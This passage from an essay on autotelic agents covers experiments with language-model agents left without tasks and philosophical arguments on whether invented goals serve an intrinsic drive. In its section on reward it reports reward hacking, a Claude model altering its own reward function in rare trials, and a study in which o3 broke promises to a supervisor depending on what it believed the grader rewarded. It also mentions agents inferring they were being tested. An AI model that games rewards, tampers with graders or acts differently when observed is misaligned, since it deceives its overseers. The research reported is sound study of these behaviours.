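People do more than borrow goals, because practice also changes what they want. A child who takes up the piano may come to hate it, or start writing songs that no teacher suggested. Voyager's experience changes only its lists of tasks and programs. GPT-4's criteria for what is interesting are the same after 160 rounds as at the start, so Voyager has the first half of the process that Colas and colleagues describe but lacks most of the second. LMA3 goes slightly further, because it builds new goals out of ones it has reached, and each run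 found some goals that no other run did. Absolute Zero's training does change the model that proposes problems, but only towards problems of a certain difficulty.

An agent can take its goal from a book and still discover something that is in no book, just as CARL found patterns its designers hadn't listed. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Is this machine playing?* that some agents built on recent language models, which had a simulated island to themselves and no assigned task, discovered a technique that the island's designers did not know was possible. To show that a goal itself went beyond human text, researchers would need to trace it to something the agent had found out for itself. A game invented after the model's training, with rules unlike those of existing games, would be a fairer test than Minecraft.

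## What language-model agents do when given no task

Most of the systems described so far had a formula, a prompt or a reward that ranked their goals. Since 2025, a few researchers have removed as much of this as they could. They give a language model an environment to act in and a place to keep notes, and record what it does.

If goals still appear, a capable model may not need a drive to set them. Or the drive may now come from the wording of the prompt or from the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Some of these experiments changed the prompt and others changed the model, so comparing them gives some idea of which explanation is right.

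### A small model that must choose a task

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, removed the least of the usual task setup. Their agent runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. In each run it writes itself a task, tries to solve it by writing and executing code, and saves a summary for later runs. It can also list, read and write files in the folder containing its source code. The program makes the agent choose a task in every run, so it can't do nothing, and the system prompt encourages it to be curious.

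Without user requests, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker, a temperature converter and several programs that test for perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data. The agent also sometimes set itself the same task again because it had not recorded finishing it in the previous run. The tasks were most varied when the prompt encouraged the agent to store each task with its actions and their results.

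The agent looked through its folder only when the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. When a user asked for more novelty, the next task changed accordingly, but the agent didn't save the request, so the effect soon wore off.

Nachkov and colleagues describe these results but don't measure them or say how many runs they did. Larger models may well behave differently. Still, the study shows that a goal-setting step and an instruction to be curious don't guarantee interesting goals. The researchers also doubt that any agent can be free of outside direction, since even a very vague system prompt constrains the goals the agent will choose.

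### Eighteen runs with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, left out the goal-setting step. The system prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each agent could store notes in a database and send messages to a human operator, who replied only when an agent wrote first. An agent ran for ten cycles, and after each one the program restarted it with everything it had written so far. Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the runs into three patterns:

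| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Theorised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent decided to study how ants mark good routes with scent. It came up with a "negative pheromone" for marking bad routes, turned this into an algorithm and wrote a simulation. It could not run the program, so it read the code and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It opened its notes first and recorded the prediction as false. An Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and went on to theories of consciousness.

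All six models had the same prompt, so the differences between them probably come from the models themselves. Szeider suggests that training has given GPT-5 and o3 a strong bias towards finishing tasks and producing deliverables. The runs also used a low "temperature", which makes a model's output less random and could partly explain why a model behaved consistently across runs. It can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 ran at a temperature of zero and still produced all three patterns.

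Some of the philosophy may have come from the setup, since the prompt described how the agent exists in cycles and the agent had nothing to act on except its own notes and one person. The operator sometimes influenced the content too. When an Opus agent asked about the "win condition" of their exchange, the operator replied that the game was not infinite "since I'm mortal", and the agent concluded that finitude creates meaning. Three runs per model suggest that models differ, but they don't show whether Opus 4.1 would still philosophise if it had physical objects to manipulate, such as blocks.

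### Thirteen agents on an island

Cloos and colleagues at MIT tested a later Claude model on a simulated island. Their agent, Eko, is the coding assistant Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, and it controls a body on the island. The island has platforms of different heights, the tallest of which is called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent reads a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours, with no images, and replies with one of six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place or throw. There is no score. Throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes, which is the island's one hidden feature.

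Thirteen agents started from identical conditions, and each spent 30 hours alone. Every hour, the system cleared the model's conversation and restored the island to its original state, keeping only a folder of text files. One file was for what had happened and another for what the agent had learned, and the agent could add its own notes and programs. The researchers added the hourly resets because agents otherwise became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

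Two pieces of text encouraged the agent to be active, though none of the instructions named an activity. A file called SOUL.md described the agent's character, with lines such as "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Whenever the model ended its turn, it received an automatic request not to stop and to "continue doing whatever you want to do". On the project's website, Cloos and colleagues describe the agent as having "a curious disposition and no goal".

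### How the agents spent their time

The agents climbed, built towers, drew patterns on the ground, invented sports and tested how their world worked. Agent 9 failed to climb the Spire at first but later succeeded by using the rock and two cubes as steps. It spelled "EKO" with 31 cubes. It then threw the ring into the ocean while testing how far it would fly, and built a heart of cubes as a memorial. After a reset brought the ring back, the agent used it as a basketball hoop. It also bowled the rock at ten cubes. It spent most of the second half of its run drawing patterns and constellations.

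The runs varied widely. Eight of the 13 agents reached the Spire, one of them only in the last hour, and four built a column at least ten blocks high. Agent 12 never got onto a platform and spent most of its time drawing figures on the ground, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. Some agents rested. After building a spiral galaxy, agent 9 wrote that it was resting on the edge and answered the next few automatic messages with a single full stop.

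To decide whether this was play, Cloos and colleagues took four signatures from older work on play in people and animals:

- **Self-made rules.** Agent 1 placed eight cubes around a monument and set out to circle it by jumping from cube to cube without touching the ground.
- **Repetition with variation.** At the start of each session, agent 12 reviewed the list of figures it had already made and chose one that wasn't on it.
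- **Make-believe.** Agent 10 arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, when the real time reached 16:00, went to stand at four o'clock as the hour hand.
- **Activity for its own sake.** Agent 10 cancelled its own juggling record after finding that it was false.

Agent 10 set the juggling record with a program it had written to keep two blocks in the air. The program reported 50 successful cycles, but the agent noticed that they had taken 2.4 seconds in total, although a single throw needs about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The program had almost always caught the block before it really left. The agent cancelled the record, added a longer wait and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

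Cloos and colleagues treat the episode as evidence that the agent pursued the activity for its own sake, the original meaning of "autotelic", because no one had asked for a record or would have checked it. But finding errors in its own code is an ordinary part of a coding assistant's job, so the correction may have been a work habit. It would have looked the same if the agent had been checking a program for a customer.

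### What the agents learned

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues tested the agents on four tasks they had never received and compared them with 13 otherwise identical agents whose memory files contained only the initial instructions. Each agent had one hour on a fresh copy of the island.

| Task | Agents with 30 hours of experience | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
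| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar overall, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar overall, and every agent built higher than 4 |

The island's twelve cubes are enough for only two of the five-block towers, so an agent that builds more must know how to make cubes with the rock. Both groups used the same model weights, so any advantage had to come from the memory files.

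The researchers confirmed this by deleting every mention of one belief from the files of three of the experienced agents, then running the edited and original versions five times on each task.

- Agent 2 lost its notes on making cubes with the rock. It went from six towers to two on average, and its scores on the other tasks didn't change.
- Agent 1 lost its notes on throwing a block in mid-jump. It then took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. However, it put more objects on the Spire than before, probably because it went back to carrying them up, which is slower but more reliable.
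- Agent 7 lost a false belief that placing blocks doesn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. It then built taller towers.

Agent 12 also falsely believed that a jump lifts the body by only about 0.02 units. Its notes listed this as "verified" and included advice not to waste time on climbing. The other agents climbed by combining a jump with a move. Agent 12 stayed on the ground for all 30 hours and in the later tests.

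The edits are good evidence that specific notes produced specific abilities, though only for three agents that the researchers selected. It is less clear that free exploration is a good way to acquire those abilities. The comparison group had no experience of the island, so 30 hours of any activity there might have helped. A stronger test would include agents that had spent the same time on assigned exercises.

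One of the new agents also made a discovery during its test, after it had built two towers and declared this the maximum possible with twelve cubes. It turned to things it hadn't tried yet, noticed an extra cube next to the rock, worked out where it had come from, and went on to build five towers.

### The throw its designers did not know about

The designers had built in the cube-making rock to see if agents would find it. But six of the 13 agents also learned that a block flies much higher if they throw it in mid-jump, which the designers hadn't known was possible.

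In its sixth hour, Agent 1 found that a block it threw picked up some of its body's vertical speed. A block thrown straight up from the ground had reached a height of 19.55 units. The agent expected a block thrown during a jump to reach about 26, but it reached 32.24. The agent suspected that its own upward motion was adding to the block's speed. If so, a block thrown while the agent was falling should reach a lower height than one thrown while it was standing, even though the block would start higher up. The agent tried this, and the block reached only 16.27.

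The island's code confirms the explanation:

block's velocity = velocity of the throw + 6 units upward + 0.35 × body's velocity.

A full-strength throw straight up adds 10 units of speed, so from a standing position the block leaves at 16. If the body were already rising at 10, the block would leave at 19.5. Because the height of a throw grows with the square of its speed, the block would rise almost one and a half times as high.

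Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had added the last term when it wrote the island's code, although the designers' description of the world didn't include it. So the agent had found a fact about the island that no person had put there. It could have learned the idea it used from a physics textbook, because thrown objects in the real world also keep the thrower's velocity.

### Whether something else explains the play

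The automatic reply urged the agents not to stop. Cloos and colleagues say they needed it because the model often ends its turn and waits for a user, and they expect better agents to manage without it. The reply can explain why the agents kept going, but hardly why one of them bowled and another drew sailboats. It also didn't force them to act, since some answered with just a full stop. But because of the reply and the hourly resets, the study can't show how long an agent would keep setting itself goals if left alone.

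The description of the agent as curious and easily bored is a more serious problem, because it is in effect a drive written in words. The system prompt also told the agent to "embody" this persona. To test the persona's influence, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without SOUL.md and with a system prompt cut to a few technical lines. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

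This is the best evidence that the curiosity text wasn't essential, but with only five runs and a fixed list of activities, the comparison could miss a moderate difference. These agents also still had the instructions for their memory files, which advised them to separate facts from hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. That advice gave them some reason to run experiments. Keeping a list of what they had done also made it easy to choose something new, as agent 12 did with its drawings.

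The judge, a language model, may also have read some of the play into the records. It searched them for the four signatures and found 682 episodes across 23 runs, an average of 38 per run for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for Kimi K2.6 and 15 for GPT-5.5. A judge given a list of things to look for tends to find them. The researchers tried to limit this by requiring visible actions on the island as well as quotations from the record, and by making clear that finding nothing was acceptable.

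In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 rated three Claude models without knowing which was which. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5 on every signature, with Sonnet 4.5 in between. The study doesn't report how often people would agree with these ratings. The claim that the behaviour has the form of play depends largely on the ratings, but the tower counts and the mid-jump throw don't.

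Finally, the agents may simply have imitated what people write about play. Basketball, bowling, hearts and constellations all come from human culture, as does building a memorial for something lost. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, since the agents were in a world they had never seen and learned things there that helped them later. This is convincing evidence that the agents learned something new, but much weaker evidence that they came up with their own goals, since borrowed goals can still lead to new discoveries. They also say they haven't identified the mechanism behind the behaviour.

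### Choosing among six potions

Molinaro and colleagues compared models with people, which the island study didn't do. In their potion game, the models chose goals differently from people. Each player had 12 practice rounds, then 144 rounds in which to choose one of six potions and guess its recipe. A surprise test on all the potions followed. People received no extra payment or credit for learning the recipes, so whatever they learned was largely for its own sake.

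The five models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models. These are the averages for the people and for each model:

| Player | Success while learning | Success in the test | Chose an easy potion | Repeated the last choice | Variety of choices |
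|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 61% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 62% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 62% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 88% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 63% | 35% | 1.41 |

Easy potions need two ingredients and hard ones need four. Variety is the entropy of the choices, calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often.

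While learning, GPT-5 succeeded more often than people did, but usually by making one easy potion repeatedly. Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an agent exploits an easy source of reward, although nothing in the game rewarded success. GPT-5 behaved much like the kitchen arm, which keeps putting the mug on the coaster when it ranks goals by competence.

In all 50 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first potion on the list most often, even though it almost always got the recipe wrong. It chose easy potions 62% of the time overall, but this average is misleading because in most runs it chose almost only easy potions or almost only hard ones. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and kept the structure of the game, the model's success rate while learning rose from 7% to 45%, so it wasn't simply incapable of the task.

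Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It learned nearly every recipe, and it chose easy potions and repeated its last choice about as often as people did. But its choices were somewhat less varied than theirs, and unlike many people, it rarely worked through the possible recipes in order.

Asking the models to reason step by step improved their success more than it changed their goals. GPT-5 then succeeded 99% of the time while learning but explored even less, with a variety of 0.04. Qwen3's variety changed more, rising from 0.20 to 0.73, still far below that of people. A prompt to answer as a university student made almost no difference to GPT-5, but it made Gemini rotate through the potions in a fixed order about ten times per game, compared with twice for people. In a follow-up, GPT-5.4 played the game on a website, as people had, and still repeated its last choice 84% of the time.

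The game offers only six goals, so it can't show whether a model would invent its own. But every player chooses from the same list, so the game can measure how much each model's choices differ from people's. By this measure, most of these models tended not to vary their goals much when the prompt didn't ask them to.

### Whether the drive is in the prompt or the weights

Cloos and colleagues contrast their agent with earlier ones, in which an engineered signal such as novelty or learning progress defines what counts as development. No such signal operated on the island, but a drive doesn't have to be a reward computed during the run. The agents chose some activities over others in recognisable ways, so something was determining their choices.

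Different models given the same prompt pursue different goals, so the drive is not entirely in the prompt. In Szeider's study, GPT-5 always carried out projects and Opus 4.1 always theorised about itself. Cloos and colleagues put five GPT-5.5 agents and five Kimi K2.6 agents on the island with the full prompt and the curiosity text, and both groups did a much narrower range of things than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported drawing on the ground. The island comparison isolates the effect of the model less well than Szeider's, because each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, with that assistant's standard prompt.

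The weights can't be the whole explanation either, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced monotonous goals in the potion game and varied ones in the island study. In the game it asked for the same potion again and again, but on the island it showed all four signatures of play. The two settings differed in many ways, including the curiosity text, the memory files and the number of things to do, so we can't tell which differences mattered.

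Most plausibly, training gives a model certain tendencies, and the prompt and surroundings determine which of them appear. Comparing a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant would help show where the tendencies come from, but none of these studies did so. A drive of this kind is also much harder to inspect than the kitchen arm's. A designer can read a drive written as a formula or a line in a prompt, but no one wrote down that Opus 4.1 should think about its own nature.

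The word "drive" is useful when a tendency is stable enough to predict what an agent will do in a new run. Without that requirement, the word could apply to any system that does anything. By that standard, GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 had a drive in Szeider's setup, at least as far as three runs can show, and Grok 4 didn't have a single consistent one. The Opus 4.7 agents had one in a looser sense, because one could predict that they would keep finding different things to do, but not what those things would be.

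Much of that difference came from what the agents had written down. Agent 12 began with the same weights, prompt and island as the others, but it concluded early on that climbing was hopeless and reread that conclusion at the start of each new session. Agent 12's experience, unlike Voyager's, changed which goals it considered worth trying, although the change was based partly on a mistake about jumping.

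## Whether invented goals are only means to the drive

If the kitchen arm drops every goal once it stops improving at it, opening a drawer may only ever have been a means to improvement. On this view, the goals that autotelic agents invent are new ways to serve their original aim rather than new aims.

### The argument and its terms

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal for the sake of another goal. Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, points out that this other goal may itself be only a means to something further, which makes it an intermediate end.

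Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, uses a two-mile run to distinguish kinds of ends. The run is a final end for someone who runs just to be out running, and an instrumental end for someone who runs to stay healthy. For someone who wants aerobic exercise, the run is itself the exercise rather than a way to produce it, and Schmidtz calls this a constitutive end. These categories can overlap, since a person may run for both health and pleasure.

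The kitchen arm can't report its reasons, so "because" needs a testable definition. For a given agent, goal g is instrumental to goal h if the agent pursues g for what it contributes to h, and would stop if h or that contribution disappeared. Goal g is final if the agent would keep pursuing it even if it didn't contribute to any other goal the agent has.

The case against invented goals then has two premises:

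1. An autotelic agent takes up an invented goal only because the goal serves its drive.
2. Whatever an agent takes up only because it serves something else is instrumental to that other thing.
3. So invented goals are instrumental to the drive.

The conclusion follows only if "takes up" means the same thing in both premises, but it could mean choosing a goal or pursuing it. In the kitchen arm, the sampler chooses the goal and the policy pursues it.

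The arm makes learning progress by getting better at opening the drawer. When it opens the drawer for the hundredth time in a row, it reaches its goal but makes no progress. So if anything here is a means to the drive, it is practising with the drawer rather than having it open.

### What earns the policy its reward

Goal GAN rewards the ant only for reaching its current goal. The ant earns the same reward for reaching a point it reaches half the time as for one it reaches 95% of the time, although only the first is in the success range that Goal GAN favours. IMAGINE likewise trains its policy on whether the current sentence has come true.

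So the first premise is false if it is about what the policy pursues. It is closer to true if it is about what the sampler chooses, but "only" is still too strong, because MAGELLAN's sampler picks a fifth of its goals at random even late in training, and IMAGINE's sampler doesn't rank goals at all.

Florensa and colleagues designed Goal GAN to train a policy that could reach as many points as possible, and favoured goals of intermediate difficulty because they made training efficient. In their plan, the drive is a means of helping the ant reach its goals. Their purposes aren't the ant's, so this doesn't settle what the ant pursues, but it does weaken the assumption that the drive must be the real aim and the goals only means to it.

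A defender of the argument could reply that the policy isn't attached to any particular goal. If someone changes the coordinates, the ant walks to the new point just as readily. Its disposition to reach whatever point it receives stays constant, so perhaps it has a single standing aim, "reach the current goal", and reaching each point is just what fulfilling that aim consists of at the time. The reply seems right that the ant is only shallowly attached to each point. But the standing aim is not the drive, since an ant with this aim would behave the same way if its goals came from a random draw or from a person. The reply therefore makes invented goals subordinate to the standing aim, not to the drive as the argument claimed.

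### Whether reward becomes an aim

Even the reward for reaching a goal may not be what the policy aims for. In slides on reinforcement learning as a model of natural agency, de Font Reaulx describes two conflicting demands on reward, that it be a simple signal to learn from and that it be what the agent is trying to achieve. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) rejects the second demand, arguing that reward reinforces the computations that led to it and that these needn't have been about reward.

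Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press comes while the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so it strengthens the robot's tendency to notice rubbish and grab it. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes the reinforcement, according to TurnTrout it has no motive to seize the button, because no press has ever strengthened a tendency to seek presses. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

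TurnTrout argues that training need not produce agents that want reward, even though it selects agents that get a lot of it. He points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If the target in a maze is the only red object, an agent that likes red objects will do as well as one that likes reward.

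If this is right about reward, the drive is even less likely to be the ant's aim, because reward adjusts the ant's network directly, while the difficulty range only determines what the ant practises. But TurnTrout limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward without planning ahead. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as one that maximises reward, does aim at reward. MAGELLAN's sampler likewise has the drive as its target by construction, because it calculates the progress available from each goal and favours the goals that offer most.

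Others think the exceptions are more common than the rule. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disputed the essay, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

In a later essay, TurnTrout withdraws one of his original arguments, that training can't strengthen an agent's thoughts about reward because the agent knows nothing about reward early in training. This doesn't hold for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

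The best evidence on the other side comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. They wanted to know how much the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The experiment had three steps.

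1. They generated thousands of fictional documents according to which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Another set of documents reversed the two preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

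The documents put the two authorities in conflict because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might infer that people share it, and then follow it to help them. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
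| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So the late model's honesty depended largely on what it believed would earn reward, and this dependence grew during training. The absolute rates are harder to interpret because, at the early stage, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps by making honesty more salient. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

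These results show that training can make a language model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about the process that trains it, but they don't show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that seeks the grader's approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. TurnTrout would count his prediction as wrong only if, among other things, the model tampered with the reward signal, and o3 did not.

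The ant can't do this, because it receives only numbers about its body and its target and can't form a belief about difficulty ranges. Absolute Zero is a stronger candidate, because its drive directly rewards the network that acts. That network might come to aim at problems it can solve only sometimes, or it might just get into the habit of writing them.

A trained policy can also end up with an aim that nobody intended. Højmark and colleagues recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead. Its aim was neither the reward nor the coin, so evidence that a policy doesn't pursue the drive doesn't establish that it pursues the invented goal.

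### Choosing an end and pursuing it

The second premise is that anything an agent takes up only because it serves something else is instrumental to that thing. Schmidtz gives a human counterexample. Kate, a teenager, wants a career but has no idea which one. She chooses surgery in order to have a career, but comes to pursue it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her original goal of having a career a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by giving birth to other ends.

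If Kate had become a surgeon purely for prestige, she would lose her reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. Her teenage wish is different because settling on surgery fulfils it. She then no longer has to pursue the wish, but she still has surgery to pursue. The wish returns only if she rejects surgery and longs for something new.

Schmidtz argues that Kate need not still be operating on patients in order to have a career, even if that is why she began. He says it is an empirical question whether people's reasons for pursuing an end stay the same as their reasons for choosing it. Someone who cultivated a love of writing because it helps with getting a university job could still want to write after retiring. Kate can also go on valuing having a career without treating it as something to pursue, just as a driver values a car all along but has to chase it only when the parking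 brake fails on a hill.

Frankfurt offers a general reason why people would choose ends in this way. Final ends give our activities direction and make what we do seem important, and without them we would be bored. MacIver (2025), describing the view on a personal blog, writes that Frankfurt thinks we take on final ends "for instrumental purposes". But an end is useful in this way only if the person really cares about it. Someone who took up the violin but cared only about avoiding boredom wouldn't mind whether a piece went well, and would probably soon be bored again. Schmidtz similarly argues that if we didn't care independently about an achievement, there would be nothing in it to be happy about.

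Designers have a comparable reason to keep the drive out of the policy's reward. Suppose the kitchen arm's policy earned reward for absolute progress instead of for opening the drawer. It could raise its success rate from 0.2 to 0.8, lower it back to 0.2, and earn 0.6 for each change. It could repeat this indefinitely and score well on the drive without learning to open the drawer reliably. An arm rewarded only for opening the drawer gains nothing by lowering its success rate, so learning progress works better as a guide when the policy isn't rewarded for it.

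Kate's case refutes the second premise if "takes up" means "chooses". The case doesn't show that autotelic agents are like Kate, and they differ from her in three ways.

- **Kate changes when she commits herself.** Schmidtz describes how people grow into an end by habit, step by step. Practice also changes the ant's network, but it makes the ant better at reaching a point on request, not more inclined to choose it.
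- **Kate's wish for a career lapses once she has one.** The kitchen arm's drive never lapses, and it judges the drawer afresh before each attempt.
- **Settling on surgery is enough to fulfil Kate's wish.** Choosing the drawer does nothing for learning progress, because the arm also has to practise.

Another of Schmidtz's examples fits the arm better. A person might be healthier eating broccoli for its taste than eating it for health. While eating, this person wants the taste, but health remains the reason for keeping up the habit. Similarly, the policy is directed at an open drawer, while the drive still determines whether the drawer stays among its goals. IMAGINE is closer to Kate in one respect, because its rule only requires the agent to have some goal, which can be any known or imagined sentence.

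### Three tests

The definitions suggest three ways to find out whether an invented goal is only a means to the drive.

1. Does the agent keep pursuing the goal when someone switches the drive off and leaves everything else in place?
2. Does it drop the goal at once when another would serve the drive better?
3. Does the part that pursues the goal represent the drive?

If the goal is only a means, the first answer should be no and the second should be yes. If the third answer is yes, the acting part could pursue the goal for the drive's sake. In the table, "design" marks an answer that follows from how the system works, and "conjecture" marks one that would need an experiment.

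| System | Keeps pursuing the goal without the drive? | Drops it at once for a better one? | Acting part represents the drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal GAN | Yes, until the attempt ends (design) | No; a third of each round's goals are old ones (design) | No (design) |
| MAGELLAN | Yes, until the attempt ends (design) | Not during an attempt; afterwards the goal becomes less likely as estimates change (design) | Not in its inputs or reward (design); nowhere in its weights (conjecture) |
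| IMAGINE | Yes; it has no ranking to switch off (design) | No (design) | No (design) |
| OMNI | Yes, until the attempt ends (design) | Not during an attempt; afterwards the goal's weight can fall a thousandfold (design) | No (design) |
| Voyager | Yes, until it succeeds or fails four times (design) | No, within the same limit (design) | GPT-4 reads the aim when it sets goals (design); the aim doesn't affect how it writes programs (conjecture) |
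| Island agents | Probably (conjecture) | Sometimes (conjecture) | They read the curiosity text (design); the text guides what they do (conjecture) |

For the first four systems, the answers follow almost entirely from the code. They count against the simple claim that the goals are only means to the drive, at least for the part of each system that acts.

Voyager is harder to judge because GPT-4 does every job. If someone deleted the aim of making diverse discoveries from the prompt just after GPT-4 had proposed an iron pickaxe, the program would still work on the pickaxe. GPT-4 would probably keep proposing sensible Minecraft tasks without the aim, since its training data describes how people play the game. In that case, the written aim would not have been the whole drive.

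The island agents have the same problem in a more serious form. In five runs, Cloos and colleagues deleted the file that describes the agent as curious, but if part of the drive is in the model's weights, deleting the file doesn't remove that part.

Whether an agent drops a goal is also the weakest of the three tests, because people drop final goals too. Cloos and colleagues say that their agents pursued goals for their own sake but held them "lightly". In one session, agent 1 noticed 25 blocks that earlier throws of the rock had scattered across a plain. It called them an accidental stone forest and, knowing that the next reset would erase them, took a last walk through it. The agent gave up the forest soon afterwards, but that doesn't show that the walk was a means to something else.

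Human games have the same structure. Cloos and colleagues cite the philosopher Bernard Suits, who held that playing a game means voluntarily accepting unnecessary obstacles. A chess player who stops for dinner may still have been trying to win for its own sake. Schmidtz counts the wish to be competent among the ends people simply find themselves with, and quotes the philosopher Sarah Broadie's remark that people set up trivial ends for the satisfaction of achieving them correctly. This is very close to a drive for learning progress. Someone who does crosswords for that satisfaction still has to want the right answers, so the goal is both a means and something they care about while solving.

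A more informative test would have to offer a replacement that serves the drive better and is no more attractive in any other way. Nobody knows the island agents' drive well enough to construct one.

Whether the acting part represents the drive is now a practical question for language models. An experimenter could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by training two copies of an agent on documents that describe its drive in opposite ways. The first copy would read that its designers' system favours variety, and the second that it favours finished projects. The experimenter would then give both copies the same half-built tower. If the first copy abandoned the tower and the second finished it, the agent's pursuit of the tower would depend on its beliefs about the drive.

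Another option is to look inside the model. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signals in Claude Fable 5 that represented its grader, and that suppressing them changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The setup could also affect the result of such a test. In early runs on the island, before Cloos and colleagues had sealed the agents off from other files, some agents inferred that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about its purpose. Such an agent might build a tower because it believes someone wants to see one.

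### How the answer depends on the part and the period

In MAGELLAN and OMNI, what "the agent" pursues depends on whether one means the sampler or the policy. The sampler selects the drawer goal only as a source of progress and would replace it with any goal that scored higher. The policy's objective is to open the drawer, and progress is not part of that objective.

In biology, too, a behaviour's function can differ from the animal's goal. A bird's nest serves reproduction, but a bird can build one without thinking about descendants. Schmidtz suggests that organisms whose only instinct was to replicate would be bad at it, and would do better with other goals, such as eating and surviving. Those goals serve replication even though the organism doesn't pursue them for that purpose. Invented goals can serve the intrinsic drive in the same way.

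The answer also depends on the period considered. Suppose the arm has begun to pull the drawer handle when new estimates show that progress on the drawer has fallen to 0 and only the mug is still improving. With four goals and a fifth of choices made at random, as in the earlier example, the drawer's chance of selection drops from 85% to 5%. The arm still finishes the attempt it has started, because the drive has no influence within an episode. Over the next thousand episodes, however, the arm will practise the drawer about 50 times instead of 850.

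Over a whole training run, the drive determines which skills the network acquires and which it may lose through lack of practice. This influence isn't visible in single episodes, but over the whole run it can make the arm seem to have pursued progress all along.

The connection between a goal and the drive can also end once training stops. A designer can remove MAGELLAN's sampler, fix the policy's weights and give the policy the goal of growing a carrot. The policy will try to grow the carrot as it did when the sampler chose that goal for its learning progress, even though it can no longer learn from doing so.

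## Definitions of goal autonomy and how these agents fare

Goal autonomy means having goals that are one's own, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what that requires. Even if the kitchen arm's policy pursues an open drawer for its own sake, the goal may not be the arm's own, since a soldier can be just as single-minded in following an order. Agents that choose their goals under a fixed drive easily meet some of the proposed conditions and completely fail others.

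### Adopting other people's goals for one's own reasons

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy works out for itself how to carry out a goal, and one with motivational autonomy also has goals of its own. A kitchen arm that obeys spoken commands has at most executive autonomy.

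To keep control over its goals, the agent adopts someone else's goal only when this serves a goal it already has. Other agents can influence it only by changing what it believes. Its beliefs have some protection too, because promises and threats can't make anyone believe something. For example, a person might accept a bribe to say that it is raining without believing it.

This condition works well for trade. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) uses Adam Smith's example of the butcher, who provides our dinner out of self-interest. The butcher adopts a customer's goal without giving up his autonomy.

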